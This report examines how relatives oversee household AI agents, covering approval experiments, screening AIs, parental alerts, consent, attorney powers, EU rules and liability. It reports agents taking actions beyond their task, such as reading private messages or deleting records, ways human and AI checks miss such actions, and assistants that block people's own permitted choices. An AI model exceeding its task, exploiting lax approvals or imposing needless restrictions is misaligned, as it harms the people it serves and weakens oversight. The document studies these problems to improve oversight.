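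Experienced developers may therefore have switched from approving every step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. They may also be giving the agent harder work, which would need more interruptions. In either case, a relative could not easily copy them, because a developer is often at the screen while the agent works and can undo most changes to code, whereas the daughter may be driving when the agent pays the heating firm.

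Yan's experiment from August 2026 is closer to a relative's situation. In it, 113 American adults who did not work in software each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and the tasks afterwards. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

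One group approved or refused every action. A second group approved or refused only the actions that an AI had flagged. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | AI screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
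| Approved when asked about an out-of-task action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Out-of-task actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This left most decisions for later, when they usually approved. They approved each of the seven out-of-task actions more often than the other two groups did. Yan cannot say why, but people in this group may have assumed that the rules they had just written already dealt with anything dangerous. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how well they were protected.

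Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that answered every request, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate for out-of-task actions from 40% to 32%. But more than a third of the group let the agent read bank transactions or private messages that the tasks did not require.

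Approval fatigue cannot explain much of this, because participants answered at most 18 requests and finished the session in about 11 minutes. They may have approved requests because each action sounded useful, or because the money and messages were not real. With real money, they might have been more careful, at least at first.

### Screening by a second AI

A second AI could check an agent's actions before they reach the relative. Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, reports that its screening AI blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the reason back to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats include any interruption for the user. The company's own figures show that screening can keep the number of questions low, but they don't measure whether people answer the remaining questions better.

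In Yan's experiment, the screening AI flagged all seven out-of-task actions and three of the 11 necessary ones. Participants therefore had fewer requests to review and spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with eight for people who answered all 18. They still approved 46% of the out-of-task actions. Blocking everything the AI flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the tasks needed. Holding actions by default would not have helped, because participants gave their approval.

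This kind of screening can even reduce protection, because it stops a bad action only if the AI flags it and the person then refuses:

share stopped = share flagged × share of flagged actions refused

Yan's screener flagged every bad action, but a household could not count on that. In a separate test, Yan used an AI to sort an agent's tools into categories so that a user's rules could apply to them, and the AI let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. If a screener also missed 14% of bad actions and people refused 54% of those it flagged, about 46% of bad actions would be stopped. People who answered every request stopped 60%, and people using the screener would have to refuse almost 70% of the flagged bad actions to match that.

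Fewer requests might help more over months than they did over 11 minutes, because people would be less likely to tire of them. The requests in this experiment described each action in neutral words and didn't explain why it was flagged. An explanation such as "You asked for help with a flight, and this action reads your private messages" might have made the problem more obvious.

Explanations may not help, though. The new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested was in effect a handmade version of an AI's explanation. It made people more confident but did not help them find more errors. A second AI that works from the agent's trace can also repeat the agent's mistakes. In the boiler example, a screener that read only the trace would accept that there was no call-out charge, while one that opened the firm's price list might find the charge. This independent check would help the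 daughter more than a clearer summary of the trace.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools alone cannot solve these problems, because "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, good oversight requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, which people keep through practice. An agent takes over the work that gave them this practice and leaves them with repetitive approvals. They become worse at checking while the agent becomes more capable and takes on more tasks. If developers also treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train the next version, they may reward confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

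Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. A second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, which fits the results from the new display. A third is that better-aligned agents will need less supervision. They reply that no agent will suit every user's needs perfectly, and that ratings from inattentive people are a poor basis for making agents safer.

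The argument combines a claim about attention with one about skill, and there is little evidence of lasting damage to skill. That evidence includes people's accounts of their own decline and early research on brain activity in people who used AI to write essays, but it concerns AI use in general. To show that oversight itself worsens people's abilities, researchers would need to follow the same overseers for months and regularly test whether they catch known errors.

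A shorter experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), provides partial evidence. In it, 36 people with basic or better Python skills completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result, and rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of those 43 cases.

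But they improved during the session, catching 28% of the hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had actually performed. The study had no group without this feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback, from familiarity with the tasks, or from both. Still, Mitchell and colleagues' argument would predict the opposite result if degradation were quick and inevitable.

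In the same experiment, participants caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task without any defect came in between. The numbers are small, but an obvious failure may make people more careful only briefly. People who often used agents found defects about as well as those who seldom did. Skill at the underlying task mattered more. Beginners in Python caught 17% of the hidden defects, while advanced programmers caught 57%.

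The evidence suggests that people check poorly when nobody tells them what they missed, which is usual at home. For example, the daughter may never learn about the call-out charge if it goes straight onto her father's card. The broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is too strong as a general rule.

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would also be hard to apply in a family. They recommend shifts, compulsory breaks, rotating between tasks, and separating the person who oversees the agent from the person who benefits from its work. A company can arrange these, but the daughter has no one to rotate with, and she benefits from the agent's work herself whenever approving an action saves her a phone call.

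### What families want from household agents

Families may not want a relative to see everything an agent does. Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, interviewed 13 American parents, each with a child aged 13 to 15, and then asked each pair to imagine agents for their home. The families preferred several agents with familiar roles to one devoted to safety: a household manager that could spot scams while handling email, a private tutor that could also teach online safety, and a family therapist for subjects such as cyberbullying.

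The families also wanted boundaries between these agents, so that what a teenager told the therapist agent would not reach the household manager. Parents worried more about privacy in general, while the teenagers were more open to the agents but wanted a say in what their parents would learn. Parents and teenagers both wanted to keep talking to each other directly. Wen and colleagues therefore propose a separate memory for each agent, asking for consent during the conversation, and selective sharing.

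These preferences conflict with the oversight that an action trace allows. A parent can check a household manager agent's payments line by line, but reading a therapist agent's trace would destroy the privacy that made the child willing to use it. If the parent does not read it, they depend on the system to alert them when something is seriously wrong. The study was small, most of the parents had a university degree, and the families were imagining agents they had not lived with. But parents already face this conflict between privacy and oversight with ordinary chatbots.

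### Parental alerts from ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent who links their account to their child's can receive notifications in what OpenAI calls "limited high-risk situations". *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the company would also notify these parents about violations of its rules on violence. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that added notifications about eating disorders.

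A parent receives an alert only if ChatGPT treats the child's account as a teenager's, the parent has linked to that account, and the system judges the conversation serious enough. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, found problems with two of these conditions. On the first, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13.

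No alerts arrived for more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, even though testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes conversations of 15 minutes, 30 minutes and an hour that triggered no alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

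*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts. A conversation contains many prompts, and not all of them call for an alert, so two alerts for 450 prompts does not mean that the system missed 448 emergencies. The absence of alerts during long, explicit conversations is stronger evidence of failure. However, all of this evidence comes from one organisation. Fowler writes about the institute as a colleague, and *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) covers the same test.

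The delay before a real alert is also uncertain. The tests show only that it can exceed an hour on a new account. If an alert needs weeks of history, it would come too late for a child whose first conversation is about a crisis. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, mentions that OpenAI has published its first report on teenagers' use, but the number of parents who have linked an account doesn't seem to be public. Many families could be affected, since 40% of American children aged 9 to 17 in the institute's survey said they had used ChatGPT.

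OpenAI could have a good reason to consider an account's history when deciding whether to alert parents. A teenager might ask about suicide for an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, and a system that alerted parents to every such question would soon produce alarm fatigue. It might also lead teenagers to use accounts their parents do not know about. But if alerts do depend on history, parents cannot easily test them. A mother who opens a new linked account, types a few alarming sentences and gets no alert will not know whether the system is broken or needs more history. If she uses her child's account instead, her invented crisis becomes part of the history that may determine when the next alert is sent.

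## Consent, authority and legal duties

A daughter who can pause her father's AI agent from her phone may have no right to do so, for instance if he set it up himself and is happy with it. She may also be responsible for something she cannot control. The table gives invented examples from one family.

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Means without the right | She can turn on a camera in his flat, but he agreed only to motion sensors |
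| The right without the means | She may legally cancel his payments, but the agent runs on her brother's account |
| Responsibility without the means | She is the only contact for night alerts, but she lives two hours away |
| Responsibility without agreement | The installer entered her phone number, and nobody asked her |

An installer could prevent the last two by asking her, before the system goes live, what she could do about an alert at three in the morning.

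### Who agrees to monitoring

Consent is permission from someone who understands what they are permitting and is free to refuse. For the kitchen sensor, the father must know roughly what it records, who sees the record and what they might do with it. Families can easily overlook the last point. In *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, older adults worried that children who knew too much about their activities would "have the talk with them" about leaving their own homes. None of them wanted their children to see them undressed, or their families to know "when they are entertaining". They also insisted on being able to turn monitoring on and off. The father may likewise accept the sensor on most days but not when he has a guest.

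Adult children are poor judges of what their parents would accept. Gaugler and colleagues cite interviews in which adult children overestimated their mothers' comfort with remote monitoring. For *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree About the Use of Location* (2019), Berridge interviewed 18 older women who received Meals on Wheels and 10 of their adult children. The children liked location tracking, home sensors and web cameras more than their mothers did. They also underestimated how well their mothers could understand the devices and how important it was to involve their mothers fully in the decision.

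The sample is small, and fathers might answer differently. But these errors all point the same way, towards installing too much and asking too little. One reason, according to *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), is that the risks and benefits of monitoring fall differently on parent and child. The daughter worries less, while her father gives up the privacy. (In ATTILA, people with the full telecare package rated their own quality of life lower, though that evidence is weak.)

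In interviews reported in *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, many only children thought a parent's wishes should come before other considerations, such as health. One interviewee compared constant monitoring to "being in a boarding school". Another saw no need for privacy between relatives.

Relatives can also see more than they want to. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, a son who had put a camera in his mother's room felt uncomfortable watching her change her clothes. One person's consent does not cover everyone a device can see or hear. Another participant's father had a camera to stop him getting lost, and it recorded the whole family in the living room.

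In *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, Rowlands (2026) summarises an essay by Steven Blum, who monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with Sensi, an AI device that records coughs, toilet flushes and snippets of private conversation. Blum asked for his father's consent, but in the essay he questions whether a man of that age can grasp what he is agreeing to. Age alone is a poor reason for doubt, and many younger people would not guess that the device records toilet flushes. Blum could check his father's understanding by asking him to explain in his own words what Sensi records and who can listen. Even informed consent from his father might not cover visitors, since some American states require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it.

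### Renewing agreement as dementia advances

Someone who agreed to sensors may not remember them a few years later. To address this, staff in the Minnesota trial asked for assent, which is agreement from someone who may no longer be able to give full legal consent. People who scored at least 20 on a test of mental status gave it in writing, and those with lower scores gave it verbally. If a person had a legally authorised representative, the representative also had to sign a consent form.

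Staff asked everyone with sensors for verbal assent again every six months. If the person being monitored wanted the system gone, the technology specialist removed it, even if the carer found it useful.

Asking every six months can still leave someone living with an unwanted sensor for a long time. A person who changes their mind at a random moment and does not speak up would wait three months on average to be asked again. Families could ask more often, but the answer probably also depends on who asks. A father may say yes to please a daughter who wants the sensors to stay, and she has more at stake in the answer than the Minnesota staff did.

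In England and Wales, mental capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 relates to a particular decision at a particular time. A person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. The law presumes that people have capacity, and an unwise choice does not prove that they lack it. A father might therefore have the capacity to decide whether to have a kitchen sensor but not whether to give an AI agent access to his savings.

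If a father has the mental capacity to decide about a sensor and objects to it, his daughter has to respect his refusal. If he lacks capacity, she has to act in his best interests, taking account of his past and present wishes, and consider whether a less restrictive option would work. For example, she might remove the bathroom sensor that upsets him and keep the one on the front door.

People sometimes object without saying so. A father who unplugs the same sensor every week is probably refusing it, whatever he said when the family installed it. Someone who unplugs the equipment only once, as happened in one Minnesota home, may not know what it is.

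### AI systems that ask the family first

Some AI systems take a decision away from the person and give it to a relative. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used generative AI, including conversational health apps and assistants that answer medical questions. They interviewed 31 of them directly. For the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment, they relied on doctors and family members.

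A 60-year-old man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder. The system blocked the change until a second person confirmed it by face recognition. A 70-year-old man got an instruction from another system to show its advice to his daughter and not decide by himself. A 68-year-old woman got a warning to leave an issue to her family, and stopped although she did not fully understand why.

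There is a reasonable case for such checks. If the reminder is for heart tablets, moving it by mistake could cause a missed or doubled dose. Doctors in the study liked having an identifiable, accountable person. Meng and colleagues add that family confirmation can let someone keep using a system that might otherwise be unsafe for them. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said limited information was now "just right" for him, though it would once have made him angry.

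But the same checks can take away choices that people are still able to make. A man with mild impairment, whose system kept telling him to consult his family, said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A 66-year-old woman said that tasks she could have finished alone now took many steps and involved other people, and that the safeguards had become barriers.

Let p be the chance that the person, deciding alone, makes a harmful choice, H the harm it would do, and q the chance that the relative stops it. C is the cost of asking, including the delay and the loss of a choice the person could have made. Requiring approval is worthwhile only if:

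p × q × H > C

When a man with mild impairment wants a reminder half an hour later, the change is usually unlikely to harm him and any harm would be small, so even the modest burden of getting his daughter's approval outweighs the benefit. Requiring her approval is easier to justify when he wants to transfer his savings to a stranger, because the harm could be serious. But if she approves every request without reading it, he has to ask permission and gets no protection.

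The burden of restrictions is hardest to see in people with severe impairment. Complaints about restrictions almost disappeared from the accounts of this group, but Meng and colleagues warn against reading that as success. People may have adapted, lost the ability to recognise or express a problem, or had carers who did everything for them. One carer said, "She just does whatever she's told." A designer who judged controls by the number of complaints could conclude that the strictest ones suit the people least able to object.

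Meng and colleagues recruited people through health centres and hospitals and interviewed them only once, so they cannot show how often family approval prevented harm. But their evidence suggests that approval should depend on the decision, not the diagnosis. They propose letting people mark the decisions they feel competent to make, and relaxing oversight for those who consistently judge minor matters well.

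### Powers of attorney

A daughter has no general authority to make decisions for her father just because they are related. He can give her legal authority to act for him by making a document called a power of attorney, but he has to do this while he still has mental capacity.

England and Wales have two kinds of lasting power of attorney. One covers property and money, and an attorney can use it while the person who granted it still has capacity, if that person permits it. The other covers health and welfare, and an attorney can use it only for decisions the person cannot make. A daughter who holds only the property power for her father could supervise an AI agent that pays his bills, but that power would not entitle her to put a camera in his bedroom.

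Without either document, the Mental Capacity Act still protects a carer who reasonably believes that someone lacks capacity and acts in that person's best interests. This might cover a motion sensor, but it doesn't give the carer access to the person's bank account. The family would usually have to apply to the Court of Protection for that. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own rules.

In the US, state law governs powers of attorney, and people commonly sign separate documents for money and health care. A financial power is useful in dementia only if it is durable, meaning that it continues after the person loses capacity. Many states now presume that a power is durable unless the document provides otherwise, but families with older documents should check.

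An attorney in either country must normally make the important decisions herself. If she lets an AI agent choose how to spend her father's money, she is probably still responsible for the choice, as she would be if a careless assistant had made it, though no court seems to have ruled on this. Being his attorney also does not give her a login of her own. If the bank or the agent's maker offers only one account, she may have to use her father's password, and the records will then show her actions as his.

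### Relatives with interests of their own

Suppose a father's AI agent asks his daughter to approve £300 a month for a cleaner, and she will inherit whatever he does not spend. If she refuses, the record will not show whether she was being prudent or selfish. Somebody else should therefore see the requests she refuses as well as the payments she approves, because refused payments do not appear on a bank statement.

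Coercion is a more serious danger. A husband who controls the locks, heating and cameras through his own account can use them to look after his wife or to intimidate her. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* calls such risks "intimate threats" and urges close attention to how monitoring changes the balance of power in a family. In England and Wales, controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or family member has been a crime since 2015. But a prosecution would come only after the abuse had begun, and the wife would first have to know that he was watching. She would be safer if the system showed her whenever he opened the camera and let her end his access without his approval.

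Siblings can disagree in good faith. A brother who lives abroad may want a camera that the sister who visits every day thinks is unnecessary. In England and Wales, a power of attorney can require attorneys to act jointly, so all must agree, or allow them to act "jointly and severally", so any one of them can decide. An AI agent that accepts approvals from several relatives also has to follow one of these rules.

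Whether an agent needs approval from one sibling or both makes a large difference. In Yan's experiment, people who had to answer every request approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. If two siblings each approved such actions at that rate, independently of each other, at least one would approve 64% of them and both would approve 16%. Requiring both is safer but blocks more legitimate actions. If each sibling independently approves 90% of legitimate actions, only 81% would go ahead. An agent that needs only one approval also lets a brother approve what his sister has just refused, perhaps without knowing that she refused it.

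### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets detailed rules on human oversight only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must let those people understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

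Article 26 applies to deployers, meaning those who use a system under their own authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, report risks, suspend its use if it may be dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months.

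Few relatives could meet these requirements, and the Act does not oblige them to. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI in a "personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) separately exempts individuals whose use is "purely" personal and non-professional. Article 26 therefore does not apply to a daughter who supervises her father's system unpaid. She does not have to be trained, keep logs or report faults, but nobody else has a duty under that article to train or support her.

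The word "purely" leaves some doubt about relatives whom a council or care agency pays. If the agency itself uses a high-risk system to look after the father, it is a deployer and could not properly assign oversight to his untrained daughter. It might try to avoid this by calling her an emergency contact, but the text does not settle whether that would work.

This exemption sensibly avoids penalising a relative for deleting a log. Oddly, though, it means that a care home must provide a competent overseer for a high-risk system, while a family using the same system has no such duty, even though it probably has less expertise.

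Article 14 still helps the daughter, because it binds the provider regardless of who uses the system. It allows two kinds of oversight measure, those the provider builds in and those it leaves to the deployer. In a private home, nobody has a duty to carry out the measures left to the deployer, which is a strong argument for building in as much as possible. Article 9 also requires providers to consider the knowledge and training they can expect of a deployer, and the context in which people will use the system. Although Article 9 was drafted with deployers in mind, that context surely includes the home.

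Most home technology will fall outside these rules. For AI to be high-risk under the product-law route, it must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an independent safety assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) state that many consumer systems, such as smart home appliances, will not meet the criteria. Under the amended Act, AI used only for convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A glucose monitor that relies on AI could well qualify as high-risk. An agent that orders groceries probably would not, even if it had access to all the father's money.

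The second route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. It includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, which might cover AI that sorts alarms at a monitoring centre.

None of these oversight duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them. This amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission may limit Article 14 for some products if other EU law already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products.

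Neither the US nor the UK has a general law like Article 14. A relative in either country depends mainly on the rules for particular products and on the ordinary law of negligence and contract.

### Rules that bind the makers

Medical-device law makes more provision for untrained users than the AI Act does. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a lay person as someone without formal education in a relevant field of health care. Manufacturers of devices intended for lay people must allow for their skills and for likely variation in their technique and surroundings. They must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that lay people mishandle the device or misread its results.

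Where appropriate, the device must also let a lay user check that it is working and warn them if it has failed to give a valid result. Parents lacked something close to this when Dexcom Follow stopped without a "no data" alarm. The regulation also requires suitable alarms for life-threatening situations on devices that monitor clinical measurements, and a power-failure alarm on any device if the patient's safety depends on mains electricity.

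These duties apply more clearly to the device on the patient than to a relative's phone. American rules classify an app that shows a carer someone else's glucose readings as a "secondary display", and require a warning against using it to decide on doses. Manufacturers can then treat the parent's alarm as an extra, although many parents rely on it to sleep through the night. British device rules, which still derive from older EU directives, require manufacturers to consider the knowledge and training of intended users, but in less detail.

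Whether a home alarm counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. A company that sells a motion sensor for "peace of mind" may avoid medical device law, even if a daughter relies on it as she would on a medical alarm. The sensor must still meet general safety rules.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may do more for such families. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Software, including AI, counts as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, which might include server logs showing whether the system sent an alert.

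The directive is especially helpful when a relative has also made a mistake. Suppose an app sends an alert two hours late because of a defect, and the daughter then sleeps through it. Her mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the father, because she is a third party, but the maker might try to recover part of the money from her under national law. If the father himself was at fault, for example because he had disabled the app, a court could reduce his compensation. The maker also cannot use its terms of service to exclude its liability to him under the directive.

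It covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. If an agent pays the wrong firm £400, the father would have to rely on his contract with the vendor, consumer law or his bank's rules. The daughter's approval could count against him with the bank, which may treat a payment she approved as authorised.

British product liability rests mainly on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable without proof of fault but leaves it unclear whether software alone is a product. The Law Commission began a review in 2025. In the US, liability depends on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether an app is a product.

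### Who is answerable for a missed alert

In the earlier example of the daughter at work, the alert reaches her phone at 6:40 pm, but she is in a meeting and does not see it until ten. Her father has been on the bathroom floor since one o'clock. She may feel entirely to blame morally, but she would probably not be entirely to blame under the law.

English and American law generally impose no duty to rescue another adult. A relative can take on a duty by promising to help, particularly if the other person gives up other help because of it. If the daughter persuaded her father to cancel his monitoring centre and promised to answer every alert, she could conceivably be sued. Even then, a court would ask what was reasonable for an unpaid relative with a job, and missing one message during a meeting hardly seems unreasonable. Parents do have a legal duty to protect their young children, but sleeping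 through one glucose alarm is far from neglect.

Any claimant would also have to show what harm the missed alert caused. If the father broke his hip when he fell, her delay did not cause the fracture. It may have caused the dehydration and pressure sores that followed, and compensation would cover only that additional harm.

| What went wrong | Who is most likely to be legally answerable |
|---|---|
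| A software defect stopped the alert | The maker, if the father can show that this caused an injury |
| A monitoring centre received the alarm and did nothing | The centre |
| A care agency made the daughter its only night responder without asking her | The agency |
| The daughter changed her number and did not tell the centre | Perhaps nobody, unless the centre ignored signs that the number was dead |
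| The alert arrived on time and she did not notice it | Usually nobody |

The last row is probably the most common case, and in it the father bears the loss. He could argue that a product is defective if his safety depends on one person noticing one notification, since any maker can foresee that she will sometimes miss it. The argument is plausible because the new directive requires courts to consider a product's foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for. No court has yet ruled on it, and a maker would reply that it sold an aid for families and never promised a rescue service.

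## Designing oversight that a relative can carry out

If a daughter has no way to stop a payment, it makes little sense to blame her for letting it through. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) builds on this link between power and responsibility and sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The person overseeing a system needs causal power (she can change what the system does or what follows from it), epistemic access (she knows enough to see what to do and when), self-control (she can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive) and fitting intentions (she wants to prevent harm). In the paper's account, the first three together make her morally responsible for the outcome, and all four make her oversight effective.

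These conditions are too general to check directly, so a family or a maker has to turn them into questions. In a hypothetical example, an agent orders medicines, pays bills and controls the heating and front door for an 82-year-old man. His daughter, who has a job, supervises it from her phone.

| Condition | Question to test in the home |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Can she stop a payment from work before the money leaves the account? |
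| Epistemic access | If two of ten requests are wrong, does she pick out those two? |
| Self-control | Does she still open requests in time during her busiest week? |
| Fitting intentions | Does she approve spending that helps her father but reduces what she will inherit? |

Causal power needs a real test, because some controls only seem to work. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options" and give the example of a malfunctioning stop button. Pseudo-options may also affect how the overseer sees her role. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

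A relative's intentions are the hardest thing to test, since nearly everyone behaves well when somebody is watching. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though making the task more satisfying might help. Letting a second person see the relative's refusals would probably help more than any change to the app.

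### How many wrong actions she stops

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so it is worth estimating how effective the daughter would be. Suppose the agent goes ahead unless she objects. An alert about a wrong action reaches her phone with probability 0.95. She notices it in time with probability 0.7, recognises the action as wrong with probability 0.5, and then does the right thing with probability 0.8. Each figure applies to the alerts that got through the stage before, so:

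share of wrong actions stopped = 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27

She stops about 27% of wrong actions, although she does reasonably well at every stage except recognition.

Now suppose the agent holds by default, meaning that nothing happens unless she approves it. A wrong action then goes through only if the request arrives, she sees it and she wrongly approves it:

share of wrong actions let through = 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33

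The same daughter now blocks about 67%. The 0.8 no longer applies because she doesn't have to do anything difficult, such as recalling a payment. However, good requests also wait if they don't reach her or she misses them, which happens to about a third of them (1 − 0.95 × 0.7).

This calculation assumes that she notices requests as often as alerts, refuses every request she recognises as wrong and approves all the others she sees. It also assumes that a request she misses never goes ahead, and that the agent doesn't find another way to get the same result. The assumption about missed requests matters a great deal, because half of the 67% consists of wrong actions that she never looked at. If she answered every request, the hold would block only the 50% of wrong actions that she recognises.

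| Change to the example | Stopped with alerts only | Blocked with a hold | Good requests that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 67% | 34% |
| Every message arrives | 28% | 65% | 30% |
| She notices 90% in time | 34% | 57% | 15% |
| She recognises 65% of wrong actions | 35% | 77% | 34% |
| She recognises 13.6% of wrong actions | 7% | 43% | 34% |

Under the hold, closer attention lets more wrong requests through, because she sees more of them and approves half of those she sees. Better recognition of wrong requests is the only change in the table that helps under both arrangements without delaying more good requests.

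The recognition figure of 0.5 is a guess, but it is within the range found by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants recognised between 39 and 65% of an agent's wrong answers. The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 refused it. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated check. The daughter would have more reason to care and might well spot a £900 gas bill, but a design that depends on her recognising half of all errors may still be optimistic.

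### Sorting actions by harm

An agent that asks a relative about every action treats changing the living room temperature by one degree like paying a stranger. Sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether they can be undone lets the relative focus on the few that need attention.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for a true undo: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, whoever made the change can restore that state without help from anyone else, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Raising the thermostat setting meets all three. Paying a new firm doesn't, because the firm has to agree to a refund. Sending a tradesman a message that the father lives alone doesn't either, because nobody can make the tradesman forget it.

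Waghmare and Sufi also warn that an action can do serious harm before anyone makes up for it. The daughter can reheat a flat that has been at 12°C all night, but by then her father may be ill. Actions therefore need to be sorted by harm as well as reversibility, as in these suggested rules for the invented agent.

| Action | Possible harm | Can the family undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder his usual tablets | Small if early, serious if late | Usually, before delivery | Go ahead, with a pharmacist's check |
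| Order a new medicine or dose | Serious | Not once he has taken it | Hold for a pharmacist or doctor |
| Pay a known firm the usual amount | Small | Often | Go ahead and report weekly |
| Pay a new firm | Large | Often not | Hold for the daughter |
| Keep the flat between 18 and 22°C | Small | Yes | Go ahead |
| Let the flat fall below 18°C | Serious in winter | Not the effect on him | Never |
| Unlock the door to a stranger | Serious | No | Hold |
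| Tell an outsider about his health | Hard to judge | No | Hold |

Splitting a task can also confine its irreversible part to a short final step. *WebGuard* (2025) rates adding an item to an online basket as low in severity but sending an email as high. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classes drafting something for a person to check as fully reversible, and messaging an outside party as hard to reverse. So the agent could fill the basket or draft the letter alone, and leave the daughter to press "buy" or "send".

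People disagree about how to classify actions. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools that their project had classified, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original ones, and 67 were stricter. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their ratings of 125 actions by coding agents agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Real families would presumably disagree too, especially about doors and money.

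Many actions are also hard to categorize without knowing the details. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, but clicking a button may be, so a second AI judges whether to ask the user. Most of what an agent does on a shopping site is clicking buttons, so the second AI has to judge most of its actions there.

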